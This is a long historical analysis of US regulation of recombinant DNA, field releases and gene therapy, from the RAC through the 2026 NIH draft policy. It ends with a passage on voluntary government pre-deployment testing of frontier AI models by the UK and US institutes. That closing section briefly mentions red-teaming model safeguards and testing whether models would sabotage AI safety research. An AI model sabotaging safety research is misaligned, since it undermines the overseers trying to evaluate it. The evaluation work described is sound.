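The rulings could still affect companies indirectly. The appeals court noted that firms followed the Guidelines by choice, that some states and cities required them to, and that judges would probably use NIH's practice as a standard in lawsuits over accidents. *Regulation for the Deliberate Release of Biotechnology Products* (Howland, 1987) adds that two firms, Cetus Madison and Biotechnica, were believed to have suspended their own trials voluntarily. Even so, the funding condition that gave NIH its power over universities had also given opponents a way to stop universities'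 trials in court. Companies did not face that risk from NIH's reviews.

### Advanced Genetic Sciences

Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, California, planned to sell ice-minus bacteria under the name Frostban. It could treat the RAC's opinion as advice, but it needed the EPA's permission to test a pesticide. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act defined a pesticide as anything intended to prevent, destroy, repel or lessen a pest. In 1984 the EPA began to apply the Act to engineered microbes, including bacteria meant to prevent frost. Companies had usually been able to test pesticides on 10 acres or less without a permit, but the EPA now wanted to review even small trials of engineered microbes.

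On 14 November 1985 the EPA gave the company permits to test two altered strains. The Los Angeles Times' *Open-Air Use of Genetically Engineered Bacteria OKd* (1985) reported that the company planned to spray a small plot of strawberries near Salinas, in Monterey County, that winter. Opponents sued immediately. On 6 March 1986 the court held that the EPA had complied with the pesticide law, according to ELR's summary of *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

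The EPA had meanwhile learned that the company had already used the bacteria outdoors. According to an editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1986), the company injected them into fruit trees on the roof of its headquarters in February 1985 without asking anyone. A later news report in the same paper places the test in 1986, but the earlier date is almost certainly right, because the company's research director, John Bedbrook, told a House subcommittee in 1986 that the test had happened the year before.

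Bedbrook said the researchers had not regarded the injections as a field test because they thought the trees would confine the bacteria. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits* reported that he conceded the company should have notified the EPA. The EPA did not accept bark as containment. Sap could carry the microbes out, and insects feeding on it could spread them, according to Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024).

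In March 1986 the EPA suspended the permit and proposed a $20,000 fine. It accused the company of falsifying its application and said that the bacteria might have caused canker, a plant disease, in the trees. That September, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the EPA had reduced the charge to "failure to adequately report" the test conditions, dropped the allegation about disease and cut the fine to $13,000. The case shows that a company could misjudge what counted as a release and that the EPA could grant a permit without knowing where the company's data came from, but it does not show that the company lied or that its bacteria harmed the trees.

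Local opposition also delayed the trial. Monterey County banned such tests in February 1986 and extended the ban in March, shortly before the EPA acted, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules*. The company had to find another site. The EPA approved the test again, and in April 1987 California allowed the company to spray a fifth of an acre of strawberries near Brentwood, east of San Francisco (Los Angeles Times' *State Gives Final OK to Genetic Test but Foes Protest*). The company then carried out the test, and Lindow ran his own that spring, more than four years after he had applied to NIH.

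By then another company had made the first authorised release of an engineered organism. Hoffmann records that Agracetus planted 200 tobacco seedlings, engineered to resist a disease, in Wisconsin in May 1986.

The fine was small, but the suspension and the county's ban together delayed the strawberry trial by more than a year. The EPA's powers were limited, however. In 1987, after the unapproved elm test at Montana State University, an EPA official said the agency could only send a warning letter to a first offender in that position (Los Angeles Times (1987)).

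### The House staff report

Congress had started looking for a better arrangement before either ice-minus trial began. Representative Albert Gore chaired a hearing on releases on 22 June 1983, three weeks after NIH approved the Berkeley experiment, and his subcommittee's staff published a report in February 1984. They described releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", meaning that harm was unlikely but could be great. They credited the RAC with leadership, but found that federal agencies generally lacked the expertise and experience to evaluate living engineered organisms outdoors. The RAC's knowledge and jurisdiction were both too narrow for the task.

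The staff wanted the EPA to do more, and wanted GAO to investigate whether the Department of Agriculture (USDA) should do more as well. They recommended putting ecologists and environmental scientists on the review committees at NIH and the USDA. They also proposed that agencies stop approving releases until an interagency panel could consider the environmental effects of each one.

Another recommendation was that the RAC stop reviewing projects without NIH funds. There was a good argument for this, because members had worried since 1980 that people would mistake their voluntary reviews for official approval, and a wrong judgement about a release could have affected neighbouring farms. But no other agency was ready to take over all of the work, so if the RAC had stopped at once, a company with an engineered plant might have had no federal reviewer. The recommendation made sense only together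 with the proposed panel or a much larger role for the other agencies.

### The Coordinated Framework

The Reagan administration chose to regulate biotechnology through existing agencies and laws. A cabinet-level working group published a 51-page proposal on 31 December 1984, including a 28-page chart that assigned products to agencies at each stage from the laboratory to disposal. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy revised the plan in November 1985 and issued it again in June 1986 as the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Which agency was responsible for a product depended mainly on its intended use. The table shows the arrangement and its main limits, as Howland described them in 1987.

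| Agency | Statute | Engineered products covered | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Human and animal drugs, medical devices, food | Concerned with products for sale |
| EPA | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act | Microbes used as pesticides | Public notice of trials at the EPA's discretion |
| EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act | Microbes for other commercial uses, such as breaking down pollutants, leaching minerals or making chemicals | Exempted purely noncommercial research |
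| USDA | Federal Plant Pest Act and Plant Quarantine Act | Organisms that were, or might be, plant pests | The first Act did not expressly cover releases |
| USDA | Virus-Serum-Toxin Act | Veterinary vaccines and similar products | Tests of purity, safety, potency and effectiveness, designed for conventional vaccines |

The EPA had to decide when a living microbe was a "new" chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act. In 1984 it proposed to judge this partly by how the microbe was made, so one made with recombinant DNA would need a full review even if an identical microbe existed in nature. Critics attacked this as inconsistent. In 1986 the EPA instead decided to count a microbe as new if someone had deliberately combined genetic material from different genera (groups of related species) to make it. It made an exception for well-understood DNA that regulates genes but does not code for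 proteins. Microbes with genes from a single genus counted as natural, though the EPA still wanted to review those that caused disease or carried DNA from organisms that did.

Small quantities made for research had traditionally been exempt from notification under the same Act. This exemption suited chemicals better than bacteria, which could multiply in a field. The EPA said that it would narrow the exemption and, until then, required commercial researchers to report planned releases of new organisms. Academic scientists with no commercial purpose remained exempt.

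The USDA's authority over releases depended on a generous reading of old laws. The Plant Pest Act of 1957 mentioned only imports and movement between states. The department's lawyers argued that regulating releases was a reasonable interpretation of its duties, and the broad powers in the Plant Quarantine Act strengthened their case. In mid-1987 the department issued the first final federal rules written exclusively for biotechnology. Anyone releasing an engineered organism that might be a plant pest needed a permit, and the USDA had up to 120 days to consider the application and assess the environmental effects. The rules did not cover engineered plants with no connection to a pest.

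A dispute over a pig vaccine involved the definition of "recombinant." In 1986 the USDA licensed a live vaccine against pseudorabies, a livestock disease, under the Virus-Serum-Toxin Act. Scientists had used recombinant DNA methods to delete a gene from the virus. Rifkin's foundation sued, saying that the department had ignored its own policy that recombinant DNA research must follow the NIH Guidelines. Officials replied that the virus was not recombinant because nobody had added a gene to it, but several members of the department's recombinant DNA committee disagreed. The USDA suspended the licence for two weeks while it wrote an environmental assessment, and the vaccine then went on sale.

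NIH kept its authority over research at the institutions it funded for recombinant DNA work. Under its 1986 Guidelines, a release there still needed RAC review, specific NIH approval and a notice in the *Federal Register*, although many plant experiments were now exempt. NIH would review companies' proposals only if no other agency had authority over them. The RAC had therefore lost most of its role in companies' field trials before many companies had run one.

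### Arguments about the transfer

The best argument for the change was that the EPA and the USDA, unlike NIH, could require a company to apply. Under the pesticide law, a university and a company with the same bacterium needed the same permit. Howland also reports that most scientists preferred federal control to the mixture of state and local rules that would probably have replaced it.

Limited authority over industry was thus a major reason the RAC lost this work, and it mattered more here than in the relaxation of the laboratory rules. But the courts had also found fault with NIH's review of a university trial, over which NIH had full authority, and the House staff thought the committee knew too little ecology. A law extending the Guidelines to companies would not have fixed either problem, or the conflict between NIH's roles as overseer and funder, which the appeals court also noted.

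Critics of the Coordinated Framework said that Congress had written the statutes it relied on for other purposes. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, argued that they suited finished products better than experiments. A regulator can ask a manufacturer for evidence that a product is safe, but researchers run field trials partly to find out what the organism does, so nobody can fully assess the risk beforehand. She wanted Congress to put a single agency in charge of biotechnology research, separate from the regulation of products. Howland thought that products were too diverse for one new agency to approve them all, but this objection does not quite apply to Fogleman's proposal, which covered only research.

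Representative James Florio called the federal policy "sham regulation" that would give the public a false sense of security, because the EPA could not keep up with its existing work. The agency listed more than 60,000 chemicals in use, but by January 1985 it had acted against existing chemicals only six times under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Howland considered part of this criticism unfair, since the chemicals problem was older than the EPA's powers, whereas regulators were involved with engineered organisms from the start. The USDA was not clearly better prepared. In spring 1986, GAO found that its recombinant DNA committee met infrequently and had no budget and almost no authority.

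The transfer also took decisions away from a committee that normally debated and voted in public. Anyone could read that five members had opposed the first Berkeley plan and that some had asked about rainfall. The EPA did not have to announce an application for a pesticide trial. NEPA was also less effective against the EPA, because courts had often accepted the agency's own environmental reviews in place of an impact statement, although Sirica had refused to do so for pesticide registration.

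This loss was real but smaller than it may seem. The RAC had discussed some companies' applications in closed session, and its public review of the Berkeley trial had missed the main environmental question. The framework's new coordinating committee consisted of senior officials who shared information and did not review individual applications. In 1987 the EPA was replacing its scientific panels with a permanent biotechnology committee of independent scientists and members of the public, who would advise it on proposals under all its statutes.

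## Gene therapy review and the committee's end in 2019

As the RAC lost its role in companies' field trials, it gained one in medicine. Human gene transfer, commonly called gene therapy, means putting genetic material into a person in a clinical study. Martin Cline had tried it in 1980 without proper approval. In 1990 NIH reviewed and approved its first gene therapy experiment, in which doctors at its hospital treated a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. They removed some of her white blood cells, used a disabled virus to insert a working copy of the faulty gene, and returned the cells to her blood.

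### Approval trial by trial

In the same year, NIH published its Points to Consider, which set out what researchers should submit before they put recombinant DNA into people. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), a notice in the *Federal Register*, each proposal went to the RAC's Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee and then to the RAC itself. The NIH Director then decided whether to approve it.

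The FDA reviewed the same trials under its own powers. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug in people must first apply to the FDA, which keeps the applications confidential. The RAC discussed protocols, the written plans of trials, in public. Its members could ask about viruses and doses, but also whether a consent form was honest or whether a disease was serious enough to justify the risk. A trial needed two federal approvals, and either agency could delay it.

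The NIH rules also reached companies more effectively in gene therapy than they had in laboratory research. A company can clone genes in its own building, but to test a gene therapy it needs patients and a hospital. If the hospital had NIH funding for recombinant DNA research, the Guidelines covered the company's trial too, and the company had to submit its protocol to NIH. It could avoid this requirement by using a clinic without NIH money, but the large teaching hospitals, which had the specialists and the patients with rare diseases, mostly depended on NIH grants. NIH still could not penalize the company directly and could only threaten the hospital's funding.

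NIH soon began to give up parts of this review. In 1992 it merged the subcommittee into the RAC and introduced six-monthly reports on the trials. In 1993 it let RAC members review single-patient trials in writing between their quarterly meetings. In 1994 it extended written review to types of trial that the committee had routinely examined and judged to pose no significant risk. Several members read each of these protocols, and the Office of Recombinant DNA Activities approved it. In 1995 the RAC agreed to stop reviewing trials unless they used a new way of delivering genes or targeted a new disease. The FDA alone approved the rest.

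The FDA was already reviewing gene therapy trials and had legal power over every sponsor, whereas no other federal body took over the review when NIH relaxed the laboratory rules in much the same way.

### The plan to abolish the committee

On 8 July 1996 the NIH Director, Harold Varmus, proposed to abolish the RAC and leave all approval of gene therapy trials to the FDA. A new committee of 6 to 10 people would advise the Office of Recombinant DNA Activities, and regular Gene Therapy Policy Conferences would debate wider questions. NIH would keep its public database of trials, including its records of harm to patients.

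NIH received 71 written comments. Of the 61 that addressed abolishing the RAC, 41 opposed it, and NIH thought most of the other 20 commenters wanted to change the committee's job rather than end it. Opinion was almost evenly divided on the narrower question of whether NIH should stop approving individual trials.

| Group | For abolishing the RAC | Against | For ending NIH approval of trials | Against |
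|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 5 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Industry | 8 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Private citizens | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Past and present RAC members | 3 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Ethicists | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Consumer groups | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Patient groups | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| All comments | 20 | 41 | 23 | 24 |

The columns add up to more than the totals, evidently because NIH counted some people in more than one group. The table leaves out scientific societies, for which NIH gave two different counts on abolition.

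Every industry commenter on the approval power wanted NIH to give it up, but a third of those who commented on abolition wanted to keep the committee. Companies had an interest in dealing with one agency instead of two. Some probably thought a public forum helped them, since several opponents of abolition argued that the RAC maintained public confidence in gene therapy. All six patient groups that took a position wanted to keep the committee, although their members had the most to gain from faster trials.

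Opponents of ending NIH approval argued that the FDA did not routinely consider moral and ethical questions. They also worried that the FDA could ignore the RAC's recommendations if NIH no longer had the power to refuse a trial.

In November 1996 Varmus proposed that the RAC keep discussing novel trials in public but stop approving them, and that its membership fall from 25 to 15. At least eight members would still come from molecular biology and related fields, but the minimum number with expertise in law, ethics, public attitudes, the environment or health would fall from six to four. NIH adopted the main points in October 1997, ending its case-by-case approval of gene therapy trials.

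He gave two reasons for ending it. The FDA had legal authority to approve the trials and NIH did not, so NIH was duplicating the FDA's work. He was also concerned that people mistook NIH's safety approval for a scientific endorsement, even though some early trials were poorly designed and had too little laboratory evidence behind them. RAC members had worried about the same misunderstanding in 1980, when they began reviewing companies' factories.

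NIH's lack of statutory power therefore contributed to the committee's decline in this case, but the weakness was not specific to industry. The FDA could stop a trial run by a university or a company, while NIH could only put a hospital's grants at risk in either case. A law giving NIH authority over companies would have made the duplication worse.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a disorder in which the liver cannot properly clear the ammonia that the body makes from protein. He controlled it with diet and medicine. On 13 September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused a modified adenovirus, a relative of viruses that cause colds, into an artery leading to his liver. The virus carried a working copy of the gene that is defective in the disorder. The researchers wanted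 to find a safe dose and did not expect the treatment to help him. He had a severe immune reaction and died on 17 September.

The FDA found that the researchers had treated Jesse Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. They had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier participants or mentioned in the consent form that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus. In January 2000 the agency halted the gene therapy trials at the University of Pennsylvania's institute. The institute's director, James Wilson, had founded Genovo, a company with a financial interest in the institute's research.

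The RAC had discussed this trial in December 1995, when NIH still approved protocols. According to press accounts after the death, some members thought injecting the virus straight into the liver was too risky, and the researchers agreed to inject it into a vein instead. The FDA later had them return to the artery, reasoning that the virus would end up in the liver anyway. Nobody told the RAC, whose future was by then in doubt. The FDA may have been right about the virus, so injecting it into a vein might not have saved Gelsinger. But the episode confirmed a fear people had expressed in 1996, that the FDA could set aside the committee's advice.

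After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked researchers who had used adenoviruses in other trials to send in any serious adverse events they had not reported. NIH rules required researchers to report these events immediately, including deaths, hospital stays and other grave harm, whether or not the treatment was the cause. NIH counted 691 serious adverse events in the adenovirus trials, and researchers had reported only 39 of them, about 6 percent, as the rules required.

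Many of the participants had advanced cancer, which probably caused a large share of these events. The FDA's rule was also narrower than NIH's, requiring rapid reports only of unexpected events that might be related to the product, and some researchers had told the FDA but not NIH. The count therefore shows little about how dangerous the treatments were, but it is strong evidence that NIH could not rely on its own reporting rule.

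The duty to report came with NIH funding, so NIH had leverage over the hospitals that broke it. Limited authority over industry therefore does not explain this failure well. NIH had used that leverage against Cline over his treatment of two patients, but before 1999 it had not checked whether its grantees were sending the reports.

### Reforms after 1999

In March 2000 NIH and the FDA announced closer monitoring of gene therapy trials and a series of public meetings where researchers would share safety data. That October NIH began requiring the RAC to finish its review before a hospital's IBC could give a trial final approval, so that investigators would hear the committee's advice before they enrolled anyone.

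In November 2001 NIH brought its reporting rule closer to the FDA's. Researchers now had to report a serious event within 15 days, or seven if it was fatal or life-threatening, only if it was unexpected and might be connected with the treatment. They covered the rest in annual reports. The change was sensible because the old rule had required hundreds of reports on the course of terminal cancer, which made it harder to notice the few that mattered. Researchers could also now use the same form for both agencies. In 2004 the two agencies opened a shared database, the Genetic Modification Clinical Research Information System (GeMCRIS), part of which the public could search.

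In 2018, NIH described the FDA as regulating gene therapy trials while NIH provided open discussion of them. The RAC received every protocol covered by the Guidelines and chose the novel or worrying ones for a public meeting. Its letters of advice were not binding, but an investigator who ignored one would have had to explain why if a patient was harmed.

### Review in exceptional cases

In 2013 NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, a body of medical experts, whether individual trials still needed RAC review. According to the resulting report, published by the National Academies, the RAC had selected as few as 20 percent of protocols for public discussion. By 2013, researchers had completed hundreds of gene therapy trials, mostly early safety trials (Medical Xpress, 2013).

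The institute's experts credited the RAC with a valuable role but concluded that gene transfer was no longer novel or controversial enough to justify all the extra oversight. They recommended that the committee review a protocol only in exceptional circumstances and that NIH keep collecting protocols and safety reports on all trials.

NIH adopted these recommendations with effect from 27 April 2016. As NIH (2016) explained, a protocol had to pass two tests before the RAC would discuss it. The local IBC, or the institutional review board that protects a hospital's research subjects, first had to decide that the protocol would benefit significantly from RAC review. NIH then had to agree that it met at least one of three criteria:

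- It used a new vector, genetic material or delivery method for the first time in people.
- Its safety evidence came from a new laboratory or animal model of unconfirmed value.
- It involved possible toxic effects that were not widely known and that local reviewers might find hard to assess.

NIH promised to answer review requests within 10 working days. The NIH Director could also select a protocol for review without a request if it raised significant scientific, social or ethical concerns. Sponsors, investigators and hospitals that joined a trial later could not request a review.

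Eleven academic institutions, companies and trade organisations commented on the plan before NIH adopted it. Most supported the change, but some found the idea of novelty hard to apply, and others did not want local committees to lose the RAC's expertise. NIH answered that the committees could bring in outside experts. When commenters asked about trade secrets, NIH said that a company could not mark a whole protocol confidential, but had to identify the sensitive passages and explain how their release would harm the company. Companies had more protection under the voluntary scheme of 1980, which let them withdraw such records.

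In 2016, the RAC publicly reviewed the first trial of immune cells edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. By August 2018, the committee had reviewed only three of the 275 protocols submitted since the change, according to RAPS (2018), an association of regulatory professionals.

The figure of about 1 percent, which NIH took as a sign that few trials needed the committee, was partly a product of the new procedure. Before 2016 the RAC's members chose which protocols to discuss. After the change, a local committee had to request a discussion, and it had little reason to do so because it could not approve its own hospital's trial until the RAC had finished. One person who commented on the later closure similarly said that RAC members might have picked more protocols if they had been able to. The earlier figure of 20 percent is a better guide to how often members thought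 a discussion worthwhile, although they may have chosen more protocols than necessary.

### The case for closure

On 17 August 2018 NIH proposed to end the RAC's review of gene therapy altogether. Without waiting for comments, it stopped accepting new protocols, safety reports and annual reports that day, and it convened no more reviews of individual trials.

NIH Director Francis Collins and FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb argued together in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that there was no reason to keep reviewing gene therapy twice. They expected it to become a mainstay of treatment for many diseases. The FDA had approved three gene therapies, two for cancer and one for an inherited disease of the retina, and had more than 700 active applications for trials, according to MDedge.

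NIH's *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018), the formal proposal, added that other systems had taken over much of what NIH had provided. ClinicalTrials.gov gave the public a searchable register of trials. The government had strengthened the Common Rule, its general regulations on human research subjects, and the FDA had just issued several draft guidance documents on gene therapy. Gene therapy was the only field of clinical research that had to send the same protocols, amendments and safety reports to both NIH and the FDA.

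Outside NIH, the bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn of Johns Hopkins University agreed that gene therapy no longer needed special treatment, The Scientist reported. James Wilson, who had run the institute where Gelsinger died, by then edited a journal on gene therapy trials. He thought that the RAC had been essential to the field and that this was the right time to close it, according to Medical Xpress' *Is the end of the recombinant DNA Advisory Committee a good thing?* (2018).

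NIH had a strong case for leaving safety review to the FDA. The FDA could stop a trial and inspect its records, and by 2018 it had experience with hundreds of gene therapies. But NIH weakened its argument by citing the Institute of Medicine's report, which had not recommended going as far as the 2018 proposal did. The Institute's experts had called for fewer reviews but had also told NIH to keep collecting protocols and safety reports. NIH followed that advice in 2016, when it defended registration as a way to keep the public informed.

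### The 43 comments

NIH received 43 comments on the plan from the public, universities, companies, patient groups and professional bodies. NIH (2019) summarised and answered them in its final notice on 26 April 2019. Few commenters supported or opposed the plan as a whole. Most of those who favoured it liked the end of double reporting, while a minority of commenters wanted to keep the existing review system.

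Ethicists and people who worked in research oversight were among those most concerned about the loss of a public forum. Some argued that much about gene transfer remained unknown, especially since the arrival of genome editing, and that the FDA, local review boards and ClinicalTrials.gov did not do the work the RAC had done in public. NIH replied that the renamed committee would discuss emerging biotechnologies, possibly including trends in gene transfer, but not individual trials. The agency accepted that clinical research always carries risks, but argued that there was "not sufficient evidence to justify the unique oversight" of gene transfer.

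This reply was reasonable about safety but did not fully answer the objection. A committee that discusses trends can ask whether doctors should edit the genes of embryos, but not why a particular consent form does not mention the monkeys. The Pennsylvania trial had needed questions about that kind of detail. However, the RAC had seen the trial's protocol and had not prevented the death, and the most serious faults lay in how the researchers carried out the trial.

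Other commenters worried about hospitals with little experience. Their IBCs had learned from the RAC's public discussions, and a few commenters said the committees lacked the expertise to judge clinical protocols alone. Some wanted IBCs to keep the right to ask the RAC for help, particularly with trials in children, or to have a standing panel of experts to consult. NIH refused. It noted that IBCs had always had to review these trials, and said that calling them incapable without the RAC would undermine their authority. It expected them to recruit outside experts when they needed to.

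Commenters also asked NIH to keep GeMCRIS, or at least to add details of the vectors to ClinicalTrials.gov. NIH answered that it would stop updating the database because it would no longer receive the information that went into it. It added that other kinds of clinical research had no database as detailed, and that ClinicalTrials.gov held some useful data.

Ending the database was the least justified of the changes. In 1996, 20 of the 25 people who commented on the database wanted NIH to keep it, including four of the six from industry. Researchers could use it to see whether a similar virus had harmed patients elsewhere, and the public could see the same information. The FDA also receives safety reports but does not normally publish them while a product is being tested. NIH could have ended the committee's reviews and kept the database, as the Institute of Medicine had advised, although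 sponsors would then have kept filing with two agencies.

A hospital with NIH funding still needed its IBC's approval for a gene therapy trial, including a company's, and still had to report laboratory accidents to NIH. The IBC could end its oversight after the last participant received the last dose. Some commenters objected that patients may keep shedding virus for some time afterward, and NIH told IBCs to plan for this in advance. NIH also exempted single-patient treatments under the FDA's rules for access to experimental drugs from the Guidelines. Critics pointed out that a virus is no safer when only one person receives it.

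The committee also lost its remaining duties outside gene therapy. Until then, it had reviewed proposals to give microbes new drug resistance that could compromise treatment. Now NIH only had to publish such a proposal for 15 days of comment before its Director decided. NIH could still ask the committee for advice, but no experiment required the committee's review.

### NExTRAC

NIH renamed the RAC the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) in the same notice. Some commenters had asked NIH to leave the committee's duties in the Guidelines, arguing that a charter would protect them less well. NIH replied that when no law requires a committee, its duties are normally set out in its charter.

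Under its charter, reproduced in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, the committee could have up to 25 members and would meet about twice a year. It advised on questions that NIH put to it, whereas researchers and companies had sent work to the RAC whether or not NIH wanted it discussed.

The new committee published three reports. The first, in December 2020, proposed a framework for identifying technologies that needed public debate. The second, in September 2021, covered gene drives, genetic changes that pass to more offspring than normal inheritance allows and can therefore spread through a wild population. NIH had asked whether the laboratory rules for gene drives were adequate and under what conditions it might fund their release into the environment. The third report, in September 2023, covered research that combines large amounts of personal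 data, such as health records and readings from digital devices. Another working group then studied how to involve the public in planning clinical research.

The charter filed in June 2023 was due to lapse after two years unless NIH renewed it. In May 2025 Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH Director, emailed the members that the committee was closing, according to a news article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The committee met online on 29 September 2025 to hear the working group's draft report. NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) allotted two hours, beginning with a "Recognition of NExTRAC Accomplishments". Bhattacharya praised the report for addressing public trust, which confused members who knew this meeting was their last. In June 2026 NIH's website still described the committee in the present tense, without mentioning the closure.

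The commenters who had distrusted the charter were therefore right about how easily NIH could end the committee. After 2019, NIH could do so without amending the Guidelines or asking for comments. Putting the committee's duties in the Guidelines would probably only have delayed NIH, which had removed the RAC from them in eight months.

The closure also had little to do with the committee's own work or with industry. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the administration, reports that the health department terminated 75 advisory committees in 2025, about a quarter of the total. Forty-nine were at NIH.

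### The draft biosafety policy of 2026

NIH is now replacing the Guidelines themselves. On 9 September 2025 NIH (2025) announced an initiative to modernise its biosafety oversight. It held six regional listening sessions, considered more than 200 comments, and published a draft policy on 19 August 2026. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* gives 19 October as the deadline for comments. According to its public slides from June (NIH, 2026), NIH plans to publish the final policy this autumn, which leaves it little time to consider objections. The new rules would take effect six months after publication.

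The Guidelines cover a technique, so they do not apply to a researcher who grows an unmodified pathogen. The draft would apply to work that poses a known or potential risk to human health from a pathogen, a toxin, a prion (an infectious protein) or a genetically modified organism other than a plant. NIH (2026) compares the two sets of rules in a table, and the main differences include the following.

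| Matter | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified human pathogens | Not covered | Covered |
| Genetically modified plants | Some need IBC approval, others only notice to the IBC | Not covered |
| Gene transfer into patients | IBC must approve every trial under the Guidelines | IBC approves products that can shed, replicate or integrate, or that need riskier handling |
| Low-risk laboratory work | IBC cannot delegate its review | One member or a few may approve certain classes |
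| Lower containment | NIH must approve every case | NIH approves first requests for the more dangerous agents; IBCs decide the rest |
| Accidents | Significant ones go to NIH, and the public can request the reports | Serious ones go to NIH, and institutions post all reports online |

An institution would also have to give NIH a written assurance that it will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. At present an institution registers its IBC and updates the list of members each year.

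The draft continues the 2019 move toward less review of gene therapy, since some trials would no longer need even local biosafety approval. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety, had suggested lighter review for standard treatments in its advice to NIH that March. It gave CAR-T therapy, in which doctors modify a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer, as an example of work that a few designated IBC members could approve. The FDA had approved the first CAR-T product only in 2017.

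The draft would leave field releases outside NIH's policy, according to the CITI Program, which trains research staff. This matters less than it would have in 1984 because the USDA and the EPA already have authority over most of these releases. The draft is stricter than the current Guidelines on public information. Anyone could read about a minor laboratory accident on a university's website without filing a Freedom of Information Act request.

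The new policy would leave private companies in the position they have held since 1976, because it would still be a condition of NIH funding. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) states that the policy would apply to all relevant research at an institution that receives any NIH money, including projects funded by others. A company that accepted one NIH grant would therefore have to follow the policy in all its laboratory work with biohazards, while a company that took no NIH money would not have to follow it unless it worked with an institution that did.

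To address this gap, NIH has asked commenters for ways of "encouraging voluntary compliance for research not subject to the policy", such as research at institutions without NIH funding. NIH and the FDA drafted the first answer in 1979, and the Guidelines still had a section headed "Voluntary Compliance" when the Federal Register (1994) printed a new edition.

Some biosafety professionals want NIH to do more than encourage companies to comply. ABSA International asked NIH for a single framework of risk assessment that "operates regardless of funding source". NIH could publish such a framework but could not make companies use it. In ABSA's surveys, one respondent wanted NIH to bring pharmaceutical companies into the discussion. Another wanted a national online tool that would set a minimum safety level for each experiment, so that managers could not lower it to save on production costs. Marian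 Downing, a biosafety consultant quoted by APHL, the association of public health laboratories, listed the initiative's relevance to private industry among the questions NIH had left open.

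## Voluntary government testing of frontier AI models

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can choose whether to let a government institute examine a new model before they release it. Companies without NIH money have had a similar choice since 1976. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law required developers to accept outside evaluation in the autumn of 2026, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it.

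Two institutes began this pre-deployment testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### The institutes and their agreements

Britain founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, according to the publication list on its website. That April it agreed to test models jointly with its new American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and to share research and access to models.

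The American institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements promised it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer. The two institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published accounts of the tests in November and December 2024.

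Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, according to a note added to AISI (2024), and the American one became CAISI in June. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in American policy from making AI systems behave in line with human values to protecting them from threats such as cyberattacks.

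CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities and signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. AISI, which already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse.

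By October 2026 CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. That month CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

The centre had stopped publishing its research on how safely particular models performed, however, and in August members of Congress had asked why. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House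 had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political considerations would influence the findings, while others thought the attention might bring the centre more money. Without published findings, outsiders can hardly tell whether either group is right.

### Inside a test

A test begins when a developer gives an institute access to an unreleased model. AISI wants to know what the model can do if someone gets past its protections, so it may test a different version from the one customers will buy. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests hacking ability with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

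In May 2024, AISI described testing models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and checking how well their safeguards worked. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for example by writing and running programs.

The methods range from computer-marked question sets to long practical exercises. To test hacking ability, AISI uses short puzzles, each with a planted weakness to find, and simulated networks on which an attacker has to complete a whole sequence of steps. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of these simulated attacks from beginning to end. To test safeguards, its staff try to get a model to give help it should refuse. They have also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research if they had the chance.

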